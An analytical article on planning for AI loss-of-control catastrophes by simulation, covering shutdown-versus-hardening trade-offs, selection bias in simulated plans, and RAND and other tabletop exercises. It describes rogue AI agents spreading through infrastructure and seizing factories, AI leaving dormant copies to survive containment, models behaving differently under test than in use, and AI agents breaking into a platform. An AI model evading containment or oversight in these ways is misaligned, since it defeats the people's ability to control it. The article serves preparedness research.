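# Planning for an AI Threat by Simulation: How Errors in Simulated People and Threat Data Bias the Plans

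## How simulation is used to choose a plan, and how its errors bias the choice

Planners use simulation to prepare for events they can neither observe nor safely provoke. They describe the event, add stand-ins for officials, companies and the public, try out responses and keep the one that works best. The result is a contingency plan, a response worked out in advance for an event that may or may not happen. Armed forces have planned this way for decades, and companies do the same for cyberattacks. In the mid-2020s, research institutes and AI developers began to apply the method to artificial intelligence, chiefly to catastrophes in which AI systems act outside human control or attackers use them on a large scale.

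Planners use simulation because they have little other evidence. No AI system has yet cut off a country's power or payments, so there is no record of how grid operators, ministers or bank customers would respond, and nobody can run the experiment. A plan chosen by simulation therefore depends on assumptions about people and the AI. If those assumptions are wrong, the wrong plan can score well and planners may choose it.

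The Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 9 October 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. The executives expected a large attack, most likely a cyberattack, that would cut people off from financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams work through a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and do not treat those scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

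The rehearsals in Curi's account deal more with the political revolt after a disaster than with stopping the AI. The planners assume that Democrats, stronger after the midterm elections, would move fast to shut AI down, and that an ageing Congress could lack the knowledge to respond well. They also expect that slowing the construction of AI infrastructure could hurt an already fragile economy. Their main preparation is to educate members of Congress now, so that the companies can influence the laws that leaders turn to after a disaster. That plan depends almost entirely on forecasts of what legislators and voters will do.

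The size of the threat is also disputed. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also quotes the reply of Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security firm Expel, who called the idea "far-fetched". A planner who wants to compare responses to the threat must still put a figure on the damage.

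### What such a plan contains

Several published frameworks describe what a response to an AI loss of control would involve. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is the most useful here because it ranks the available measures by how much they harm the people they protect. The response starts with containment, which means cutting the AI off from the data centres, networks, robots, factories and electric power it needs to run. The next stage is threat neutralization, which means removing the AI from wherever it persists. A contained system might have left dormant copies of itself on consumer devices, and if the authorities lifted the restrictions before finding them, the incident could start again. The last stage is recovery, which has to repair the damage done by both the AI and the containment.

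Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. Class 0 measures, such as closer monitoring or isolating the affected system, stay within a single facility. Class 1 measures restrict infrastructure that other people depend on, for example by shutting down cloud regions or severing networks. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power and production. Gruetzemacher expects their side effects on medicine, food and water to reach billions of people, so he reserves them for imminent human disempowerment. For accidental problems, such as a runaway interaction between many AI systems, he proposes triggering measures automatically, with circuit-breakers like those that halt trading when a stock market falls. Against an AI that actively resists, he proposes deliberate escalation, with each step held until someone has verified that it worked.

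Other frameworks emphasise different measures. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the policy research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and asked AI developers to write escalation protocols and hold regular training on them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, focused on restricting in advance where people deploy an AI system, what resources it can reach and what permissions it has. They too called for emergency response plans that are easy to carry out.

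A planner who has these documents must still choose between severing networks and spending money earlier on resilience. Simulation is one way to decide. Severing networks is a drastic step that works only if the people who run the networks carry it out. Gruetzemacher notes that Class 1 measures assume an AI whose survival depends on infrastructure that authorities can reach and control, and he warns that planners must validate this assumption before they rely on it against an AI that resists. He uses "resilience" to mean building systems so that an AI can do less damage to them and so that society can bear a shutdown.

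### The search, step by step

The search starts from a description of the threat. Planners use threat data, which include test results, incident reports and expert judgement, to infer what the AI can do, what its goals are and how fast it moves. Sources disagree about what counts as "loss of control". The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as Gruetzemacher quotes it, reserves the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI defines it much more broadly, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Stix and colleagues plotted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and by how hard they would be to interrupt, and their categories run from events that people could contain fairly easily to human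 extinction. A response designed for one end of that range is of little use at the other. Somani and colleagues also point out that AI models may behave differently in tests than in use, so planners who rely on test results may be describing a different threat from the one they will face.

Planners then need simulated agents, which stand in for people or organisations. The simplest kind is a rule, such as "each network operator obeys a shutdown order with probability 0.9". An agent-based model is a computer model in which many agents follow stated rules and their interactions produce the overall result. Rules take very little computing power, and a critic can inspect them and ask where the 0.9 came from, but they leave out whatever their author did not think of.

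A role-player is a person who acts the part of someone else. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator leads people playing decision-makers through a scripted crisis and asks what they would do. In a wargame, the players' moves change what happens next. RAND used role-players in its exercises on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Role-players contribute human judgement, along with misunderstandings and quarrels that someone writing rules for a simulation would not have included. But they know that nobody will lose real power or money, and a former official may not act as the serving minister would. The exercises are also too slow to repeat a thousand times, since one scenario can take half a day.

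The newest stand-in is the language-model agent. The planner gives a large language model a role and a situation, and the model writes the agent's choices. These agents can respond to events that nobody wrote a rule for, and a planner can run thousands of them. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* reports that armed forces already use AI to design and populate war games, and gives the example of NATO staff who used an AI-enabled environment to write exercise material.

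Once the planners have set up the threat and the agents, they run each candidate plan. Each run needs a way to decide what effect a move has in the simulated world, such as how much of the attack stops if nine in ten operators disconnect their networks. This is called adjudication, and the adjudicator may be a human referee, a rulebook, an equation or another language model. Adjudication gets less attention than the players do, although it can determine the result on its own. For example, a referee who believes that shutdowns work will rule that they stop the attack, which biases the exercise toward plans that rely on them.

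Planners next score the plans, which requires deciding what counts as success. In *How to get your tabletop exercise started*, Hurley collected advice from companies that run cyber exercises. One of them, CYGNVS, recommends that leaders set the success criteria before the exercise, using measures such as response time and whether people escalated the problem along the proper path. A researcher at another firm described an exercise without such preparation as "infosec Dungeons and Dragons", a game with no measurable result. Choosing criteria afterwards is also risky because almost any plan can look good on some measure. Once the plans are scored, planners keep the one with the best score. They may compare three or four plans informally in a tabletop exercise, or thousands with a computer.

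How much to trust the winning plan depends on fidelity, which is how closely a simulated agent or world matches the real one in the respects that matter to the plan. For a shutdown plan, a simulated operator only needs to be realistic about whether it disconnects the network. One that talks convincingly like a network engineer but disconnects more readily than a real engineer would has low fidelity for this purpose.

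People often confuse two procedures related to a simulation's fidelity, calibration and validation. Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output fits known data. Validation means testing the simulation against real observations that were not used to build it. Suppose operators obeyed 90 per cent of the orders in past drills, so a modeller calibrates the model by setting the probability that an operator obeys to 0.9. The model now matches the drills, but this is no evidence of how operators would respond to a real order, which would cut off service to their own customers. To validate the 0.9, the modeller would need the record of a real order that was not used to set it.

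### Shutdown or hardening: a worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how an error in predicting people's behavior can bias the choice of plan. Suppose an AI system is attacking critical services through the network. Let *h* be the harm it can do if nobody responds, in arbitrary units, and let *c* be the share of network operators who comply with an order to disconnect. The planners are choosing between two plans.

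A network shutdown costs 20 in disruption, and the AI continues to do harm through the networks of operators who do not comply. The total cost is therefore 20 + *h*(1 − *c*), where *h* is the harm the AI would do without any response and *c* is the share of operators who comply. Hardening critical systems in advance costs 30 and leaves a fifth of the harm, so its total cost is 30 + 0.2*h*, however many operators comply.

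Shutdown is the better plan when 20 + *h*(1 − *c*) is less than 30 + 0.2*h*. Rearranging gives the condition

*c* > 0.8 − 10/*h*.

With *h* = 100, the threshold is 0.7. Suppose the simulated operators comply at a rate of 0.9. Shutdown then costs 20 + 10 = 30 and hardening costs 50, so the planners choose shutdown. If real operators comply at a rate of 0.5, shutdown costs 20 + 50 = 70, while hardening still costs 50. The planners have picked the worse plan, and they had no reason to suspect it because shutdown won by 20 in the simulation.

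The threshold moves with the harm:

| Harm *h* | Compliance above which shutdown is better | Cost of hardening | Cost of shutdown if *c* = 0.9 | Cost of shutdown if *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.55 | 38 | 24 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 70 | 40 | 120 |

So the planners cannot decide how accurate their simulated operators need to be until they know something about the AI. If the true compliance rate is 0.6 and *h* is 40, shutdown is slightly better, with a loss of 36 against 38 for hardening. If *h* is 200, hardening is better, with a loss of 70 against 100 for shutdown. Planners who measured compliance perfectly but modeled a strong AI as a weak one would still choose the wrong plan.

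The size of the mistake also depends on both harm and compliance. Shutdown's cost minus hardening's cost is *h*(0.8 − *c*) − 10, where *h* is harm and *c* is compliance. An error of 0.1 in *c* therefore shifts the comparison by 4 points when *h* is 40 and by 20 points when *h* is 200. Planners who believe *c* is 0.9 when it is really 0.5 choose shutdown, which is worse than hardening by 2 points in the first case and 50 in the second. Poor simulation of people does the most damage when the threat is greatest, which is also when planners have the least experience to check the simulation against.

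Two errors can also hide each other. Suppose the truth is *h* = 40 and *c* = 0.6, so that shutdown is narrowly right, but the planners believe *h* = 200 and *c* = 0.9. They also choose shutdown, expecting 40 against 70. Someone who later learned the choice was correct might credit the simulation, even though both inputs were badly off.

Even correct averages can bias the choice if the planner treats people's behaviour as independent of the threat they face. Suppose half of all attacks are mild, with *h* = 40 and operator compliance of 0.9. The other half are severe, with *h* = 160, and compliance falls to 0.5 because operators are frightened, overwhelmed or cut off. Average harm is 100 and average compliance is 0.7. If the planner puts these averages into the formulas, shutdown and hardening tie at 50. Calculating each kind of attack separately gives shutdown a loss of 24 in the mild case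 and 100 in the severe one, for an average of 62, while hardening still averages 50.

The formulas are also assumptions. The term *h*(1 − *c*) is an adjudication rule that makes harm fall in exact proportion to compliance. That rule would not hold for an AI that can spread from a few surviving networks. If the AI could do half its harm through the last tenth of the networks, the total damage under shutdown at *h* = 100 and *c* = 0.9 would be 70 instead of 30, and hardening would be the better plan even with high compliance. The figure of 20 for disruption matters just as much, given how heavily Gruetzemacher weighs collateral damage. If it were 40, the compliance threshold at *h* = 100 would rise from 0.7 to 0.9.

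### The optimizer's curse

The example has two plans with exact scores, but real searches compare more plans, and each score depends partly on chance. For instance, the simulated operators at an important exchange may comply in one run but not in the next. Choosing the plan with the best score then adds another bias, even when each score is right on average.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) traces the name of this bias, the optimizer's curse, to a 2006 paper by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, who showed that estimates for the alternatives people select are systematically too high. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the errors in its estimate happened to favour it, so favourable errors are more common among top-ranked plans than among plans in general. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to derive the same bias for costs, where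 the lowest of several noisy estimates is, on average, below that option's true cost. The paper relates this to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits the noise in its training data and then does worse on new data.

The size of the bias is known for the simplest case, in which the plans are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. On average, the highest-scoring of 10 plans then looks about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is. The figure rises to 2.5 with 100 plans and 3.2 with 1,000. The bias keeps growing slowly as more plans are compared, unless the scores also become more precise.

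Plans are seldom all equally good, and real differences weaken the effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for a related problem, the selection of changes to an AI system by their measured benefit. When the candidates' scores come from a fresh selection set, the expected overstatement is

(1 − *r*) × *σ* × *κ*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the measured scores, *κ* is the factor that depends on the number of candidates (the 1.5, 2.5 or 3.2 above) and *r* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If half of the variation is real, the bias is half as large. If all of it is noise, the formula returns the simple case.

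The rule "adopt the new plan if it beats the old one" can lead people to adopt a worse plan. The same paper considers a single candidate that does harm of size *e*, measured with an error whose standard deviation is also *e*. About one time in six, the error is large enough to make the candidate look like an improvement. The average error in those cases is about 1.53*e*, so the people who accept the candidate believe they have gained about half of *e* when they have lost *e*. An organisation that tests many bad plans and adopts those that pass will accumulate such losses.

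The curse also biases the choice towards plans that the simulation scores imprecisely. Suppose one plan has a true cost of 50 and its score has a standard deviation of 2, while another has a true cost of 55 and a standard deviation of 20. The worse plan will appear cheaper about 40 per cent of the time. In planning for an AI threat, the hardest plans to score are often the drastic ones, because no comparable event exists.

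Overrating a plan and choosing the wrong plan are separate failures. If several plans are equally good, it doesn't matter which one officials choose, but an inflated score still does harm because they use it to decide how much to hold in reserve and whether to prepare a second line of defence. *Valuing Winners* makes a similar distinction for randomized experiments, where one objective is to find the best option and another is to estimate its effect accurately, because people need that estimate to justify using the option.

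Planners have good remedies as long as the errors are random. They can shrink the errors by averaging over more runs. If a single run has a standard deviation of 20 points and each plan is run once, the best-scoring of 100 equally good plans will look about 50 points better than it is. That gap falls to about 5 points with 100 runs per plan and half a point with 10,000. Planners can also score the winner again using only new runs. Those runs played no part in the selection, so their random errors don't bias the winner's new score. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021), a paper on the design of clinical trials, recommends an independent calculation of the winner's value for this reason.

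### Errors that more runs leave untouched

Both remedies fail against a structural error, which is an error in how the simulation is built, such as the overstated compliance of the simulated operators. At *h* = 100, that overstatement makes the cost of shutdown look 40 points too low in every run. If each run also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical (root-mean-square) error of the score is about 45 points after one run. It is just over 40 after 100 runs, and more runs cannot bring it below 40. After 10,000 runs, the planners can report a cost of 30, give or take 0.4, for a plan whose real cost would be 70. That narrow margin is correct for the simulation, but a reader could easily think it applies to the world. Scoring the winning plan again in the same simulation gives the same 30.

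A structural error can change which plan is chosen if it affects some candidates more than others. If every plan relied on operators' compliance to the same degree, the error would raise all their scores equally and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking flips because hardening does not rely on compliance at all. With a thousand candidates that rely on compliance to different degrees, those that rely on it most will rank highest. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the search selects for dependence on a false assumption, and adding candidates gives it more chances to find a plan that depends on nothing else.

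The main statistical worry about populations of language-model agents is that they share errors, which averaging does not remove. People make mistakes partly for reasons of their own, so much of their error cancels in the average. Agents that run on one language model share its training, and could all have the same tendency to obey official orders too readily. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, the average of a thousand agents is about as precise as the average of five independent ones. The problem is more obvious in rule-based agents, because a modeller who enters one wrong number for all operators gives them all the same error. Role-players from the same profession may also share errors.

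Agreement among simulated agents is weak evidence for the same reason. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military exercise in which one AI assistant summarises an invented missile strike, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The officer sees three consistent products that all derive from one fiction. A planner who sees a thousand simulated operators agree to disconnect is in much the same position. Asking the same agents more questions will not help, but an observation from outside the simulation would, such as how many operators disconnected the last time someone gave them a real order.

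## RAND's exercises on a cyberattack by rogue AI agents

Network operators can obey or refuse a shutdown order only if someone in government gives one. Starting in spring 2025, RAND put that decision to officials, former officials and policy analysts in Robot Insurgency, a tabletop exercise in which rogue AI agents attack infrastructure around the world. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, each with different players. Infinite Potential is also the name of the RAND platform that hosts the exercises, and most report titles in the series begin with it.

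RAND calls the series Day After AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical technology that some researchers define as an AI able to perform every intellectual task at least as well as a human. Researchers had used the "The Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation before RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* applied it to attacks on information systems.

### How a run works

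A run takes two hours and requires at least ten players, who don't need to prepare. In Robot Insurgency, they play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a security crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Players represent the interests of their assigned post but don't have to imitate anyone who has held it. An expert briefs them on the crisis and takes their questions. They then discuss courses of action drawn up by their fictional staffs and advise the president on how to respond.

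In the first turn, the players learn of a massive cyberattack on software-controlled machines, including autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and an intelligence assessment describes similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players receive confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through digital systems across the world, and are taking over factories. The agents do not communicate, and their motives are unknown.

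At the end the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response. In some runs the players also consider what could have prevented the crisis. RAND analysts then go through the notes to find the issues that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wanted, and the "playbooks", or ready-made response plans, they lacked. Notetakers record needs implied in discussion as well as those players stated, so the findings are partly the analysts' interpretation.

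### What the players asked for

All four groups tried to work out who had attacked, because their preferred response depended on the attacker. If it was China, they would consider the attack an act of war and want to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they would want China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

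Smith and colleagues report that players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The conflict they describe arises mostly because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to help contain an AI. Mistaking terrorists for a rogue AI would do less diplomatic damage, because either response would call for Chinese cooperation.

The players therefore asked for a way to trace AI-enabled attacks quickly. They also wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. The week between turns is a plausible delay. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside the company in July 2026, six days after its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face had ended.

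Some measures would help no matter who was behind the attack. The players named hardening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, meaning that the government would take them regardless of attribution. This is a weaker property than having no regret in decision theory, where a plan's regret in a given situation is how much worse it does than the best available plan. In the worked example of the previous section, hardening costs 38 against a weak AI (*h* = 40) while a shutdown that nine in ten operators obey costs 24, so hardening has a regret of 14 even though it helps. Robust planning methods, which compare plans across several possible threats, can help decide how much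 to spend on such measures.

Every group wanted to shut down infected machines and isolate critical infrastructure from the attack, but all doubted that the government could do it. The players did not know which systems were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They had no list of infrastructure to disconnect, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. A shutdown would also need the cooperation of the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, in case the attack had compromised their software. In two of the runs that worked backwards from the crisis, players raised concerns about the security of such switches and about civil rights.

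The players also asked what their own emergency measures would do to the economy and society. So they were missing the same quantities that had to be invented for the worked example, which are how much of a shutdown the operators would carry out and how much disruption it would cause. This is probably the exercise's most useful result for anyone who wants to build a computer model of a shutdown, because it identifies what to measure.

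After the second turn revealed the attacker, the players wanted to capture copies of the AI and study them fast enough to find countermeasures. Many pointed out that private companies employ most of the people who can do this, so the government might need to partner with AI developers. All four groups wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. These ideas covered much of the range that Gruetzemacher classifies by collateral harm. All four groups also wanted backups for critical infrastructure and a communication channel with China set up before the crisis.

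Smith and colleagues report that players in one run objected that agents as widespread as those in the second turn would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications too. Every group's recommendations relied on large-scale coordination with companies and foreign governments, so if the players were right, most of the recommendations would fail for lack of working telecommunications.

Regardless of who had attacked, players wanted a detailed plan, written in advance, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised systems. They said the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities needed for such a plan.

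### Who played

The four groups were very different from one another:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

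Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former officials. Eleven of them played in the fourth run, and the other six were among the 39 players in the other three runs. The fourth group was therefore a fairly good stand-in for a real committee, while nine of the twelve people in the third were junior analysts. RAND also looked for people with an interest in AI. It started with offices that dealt with AI policy, then added agencies with major national security duties, people recommended by invitees or RAND's own experts, and policymakers who had shown an interest in AI and worked on it. A real cabinet would probably contain fewer people who had thought about rogue AI before the attack.

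All the players took US government roles. Nobody played a network operator, an AI company, the Chinese government or the AI. The exercise can therefore offer some evidence of what US officials would order, but hardly any of how others would respond.

The designers also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs to sharpen the discussion. These changes were sensible in an exercise meant to generate ideas, but they make the runs harder to compare. If the officials in the fourth run raised a topic that the analysts in the first did not, the cause could be the officials' experience or the changes.

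Players discussed the public's reaction in only two of the four runs. In the first turn they worried about panic, and in the second about people taking action against the machines. Some players wanted to encourage civilians to destroy machines that could pose a risk. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck systems the country needed to resolve the crisis, and the two sides did not reach agreement. Smith and colleagues do not identify the two runs, so a reader cannot tell whether officials or analysts raised the subject. The industry planners in Curi's article, by contrast, prepare mainly for a public revolt.

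Four runs are also very few for estimating how often a concern would come up. Even if the four groups were a random sample of the groups RAND might have assembled, a concern raised by two of them would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 93 per cent for the share of such groups that would raise it. Even a concern raised by all four might not be one that most groups would raise. If slightly under half of such groups would raise it, all four would still do so about one time in twenty.

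### What the script settled in advance

RAND set the exercise 12 to 18 months in the future and told players to assume that technology, geopolitics and existing vulnerabilities had changed little. The large exception is that AI agents have become able to spread through infrastructure worldwide, while the defences are still today's. In reality, defenders might by then have AI tools of similar strength, and at least some players in every run argued that the country would need them. Keeping the rest of the world unchanged lets players grasp the scenario quickly enough for a two-hour exercise, but it favours the attacker.

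The problem is also narrower because the AI agents do not communicate. An AI that communicated could bargain, make threats or impersonate the officials trying to coordinate against it, and the players would have had to prepare for each of these. Faced with silent agents, the players asked for research into what a rogue AI might want and how to talk to it. Smith and colleagues say they emphasised loss of control because the possible harm is so large, although nobody knows what form it would take. The script is therefore one imagined threat among many, and its details do not come from threat data.

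Even the finding about attribution partly reflects how the scenario was written. RAND withheld the attacker's identity and made the response to that uncertainty one of the first turn's decisions, so unsurprisingly every group discussed who was responsible. In the scenario, the government is also considering military options against suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems, so the players did not have to think of these themselves. Their own contribution was to explain why attribution mattered so much, by working out how differently they would have to treat China depending on who the attacker was.

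The most serious limit is that Smith and colleagues do not describe any adjudication of the players' moves. RAND wrote both turns beforehand, and by the second turn the agents have spread across the world whatever the players recommended in the first. A group that ordered a nationwide shutdown on the first day would receive the same news as a group that had spent the turn preparing for war with China. In effect, RAND decided in advance that nothing the government does in the first week stops the agents. The exercise ends before anyone has to judge the players' responses to the second turn.

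Robot Insurgency could therefore show that players wanted a targeted shutdown, but not that a shutdown would work. It does not measure the harm *h* or the compliance *c* from the worked example, and it does not score any plan. Many players thought that an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but this view calls for the same caution because they were responding to a script in which the agents had already spread everywhere.

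### RAND's case for the method

Smith and colleagues defend gaming because so little is known about AGI. It does not exist, experts disagree about what it would be, and its effects could be enormous. Smith and colleagues think the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through policy made in advance. They expect it to respond to crises as they come, though it can at least prepare contingency plans. They say a game is useful when nobody yet knows which factors in a problem matter or how they are connected, because the players' decisions and disagreements reveal this. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises at RAND, says they are meant to improve preparedness rather than to predict what will happen.

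This is a good argument for running such exercises early, when planners need candidate plans and a list of the questions that the choice between them depends on. A planner who had never considered the conflict between confronting China and asking for its help would learn something important in one afternoon. But it is not a reason to rank plans by how often players asked for them. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, a page that introduces the series to the public, goes further and says that the games help to "test strategies". Players in a format like Robot Insurgency's can criticise a strategy and find gaps in it, but a test would also need some way for the strategy to fail.

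RAND kept the format short so that it could repeat the exercise with many audiences. Around the time of the first published report, in October 2025, Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. RAND now reports hundreds of runs. Smith and colleagues hope that enough runs of a single scenario will let them judge which policies are best. More runs would give a clearer picture of what players want and whether officials want different things from analysts. But the runs don't measure what the policies do, so adding more cannot alone show which policies are best.

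RAND's other proposals are more promising. In future runs, some players might be able to attribute the attack quickly, or might face a scenario in which the government has already invested in protecting infrastructure. Comparing groups with and without rapid attribution could show whether it helps people decide sooner or agree, which would be a real finding about people. The version with protected infrastructure is harder to interpret, because whoever writes it must decide how much damage the protection prevents, and so judges how well the investment works before play begins. RAND also plans to ask players to criticize finished playbooks. Former officials are well placed to do this, since they may notice that a plan relies on an agency with no authority to carry it out.

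### Which findings survive a change of script

RAND has also run games with other scripts, which help to separate what players want in general from what Robot Insurgency led them to want. Its synthesis on AI loss of control combines 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. They used five scenarios: Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, Business and Civil Society, and two about energy, one set in Europe and the other on the Korean Peninsula. The synthesis collects the preparations that players thought necessary for a time when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. It covers more kinds of crisis than Robot Insurgency, but with about five games per scenario, it has little more evidence on each.

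The game counts in different reports cannot simply be added. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and societal impacts (2026) also covers 26 games, played between April 2025 and May 2026, and it too includes the Business and Civil Society scenario. Another *Infinite Potential* report, on 17 games held in Europe or with European scenarios, covers some of the same months. A finding that appears in several reports may partly come from the same games.

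The Societal Warfare games offer a sharper comparison because their script has a different attacker, China. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report (2026) covers seven of these games, played between June 2025 and April 2026 by former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the script, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI, including lost jobs and safety fears, and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence, cyber intrusion and physical attack in time to respond. They also worried that state and local officials would face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. RAND recommended speeding up attribution, designating a clear lead agency for campaigns that cross state borders, responding jointly with allies, and treating public trust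 as a matter of national security.

These games did not test how the public reacts to hostile messages. Nobody played the public, and the script started from a campaign that exploited existing grievances. In that report, RAND says players found that such messages succeed because the people they target already distrust the government and AI firms, not because the messages are convincing. The players may well be right, but their agreement shows only that they found the premise believable.

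*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises with senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each exercise had 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members, so at least 45 took part, compared with 17 across all of Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional government-funded AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, which anyone can download and run. The government then loses the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer.

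The European officials spent much of their time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and asked for thresholds agreed in advance. Somani and colleagues had noticed the lack of such thresholds when they looked at emergency preparedness. The officials also wanted regular reviews of how exposed their infrastructure was, and practical warnings for those most at risk instead of general alarms. Attribution was prominent in Robot Insurgency but was not a main issue here, where the officials already knew from the script that criminals were misusing a known model. The demand for attribution thus seems to depend on whether the scenario leaves the attacker's identity uncertain, as a real attack often would.

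The most widespread wish is for governments to be able to assess AI systems themselves. In Robot Insurgency, players needed this ability to understand the agents that had attacked them. In the European exercises, officials had only the developer's own account of FlowGPT's risks. The report on economic disruption recommends the same capacity so that governments need not rely on what AI companies report about themselves. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the same need in Two Moonshots, a scenario in which China starts a 200-billion-dollar programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built it and asks for government support. Players in the scenario's six runs had to judge whether such technical claims were true.

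The threats in these scripts differ so much that no single plot can explain the result. But the runs had the same organiser, and many players came from security policy and think tanks, so the result could reflect a shared blind spot rather than a shared insight.

Calls for plans and playbooks are even more common, but they are weaker evidence because RAND runs the exercises partly to find out which playbooks are missing, and its notetakers listen for mentions of them. Any group's notes would therefore include such a call unless the group was very satisfied with the government's preparations.

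Several reports also discuss international cooperation, but with different partners. Players facing a rogue AI wanted a channel to China. In Societal Warfare, where China was the attacker, RAND recommended joint action with allies. The European officials debated whether to share intelligence only with trusted partners or also with potential adversaries. A planner who only counted requests for "cooperation" would miss that the scripts lead to nearly opposite policies.

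Other requests were specific to one scenario's plot. Only Robot Insurgency gave players a reason to ask for weapons against a rogue AI, and the European officials worried about turning against a national champion because the script had their state fund one. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, in which the most urgent request was for biological surveillance and early warning.

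Two Moonshots also showed that the advice from a run depended partly on whom RAND had invited, even when the script and briefing were the same. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down Chinese AI. Those who put more weight on the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

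## Role-played AI races and takeovers: Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise

In RAND's Robot Insurgency, players faced the same second turn whatever they had recommended in the first. In two other games, the players' moves change what happens, so a strategy can fail. Researchers from the universities of Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State developed Intelligence Rising, which simulates a race between countries and companies to build very advanced AI. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI, runs an exercise about the last months before AI becomes more capable than its makers. The organisers call these two games tabletop exercises, although the games work like wargames.

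### How Intelligence Rising works

The players, usually eight to twelve, form four teams. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*. Each turn represents two years, in which a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among AI projects. The teams commit to their choices without knowing the others', and they may keep some of their own secret. The facilitator then decides what happens.

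AI progress follows a "technology tree", a chart of which advances make others possible. Teams move up the tree by investing in research. "Radically transformative AI", at the top, would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Each team also has a budget and scores for diplomatic, military and cyber power, which help determine whether its actions succeed.

Nobody plays the AI. When a team deploys a radically transformative system, a dice roll determines whether it is safe. If several teams deploy one, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system is enough for a bad ending.

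### What three facilitators remembered

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Their evidence is what three facilitators remembered. The facilitators had filled in a report form after only 17 of the games. Each reread the forms from their own games and listed recurring storylines and behaviours. A fourth author, who had not run any games, then led a session in which the facilitators grouped their answers.

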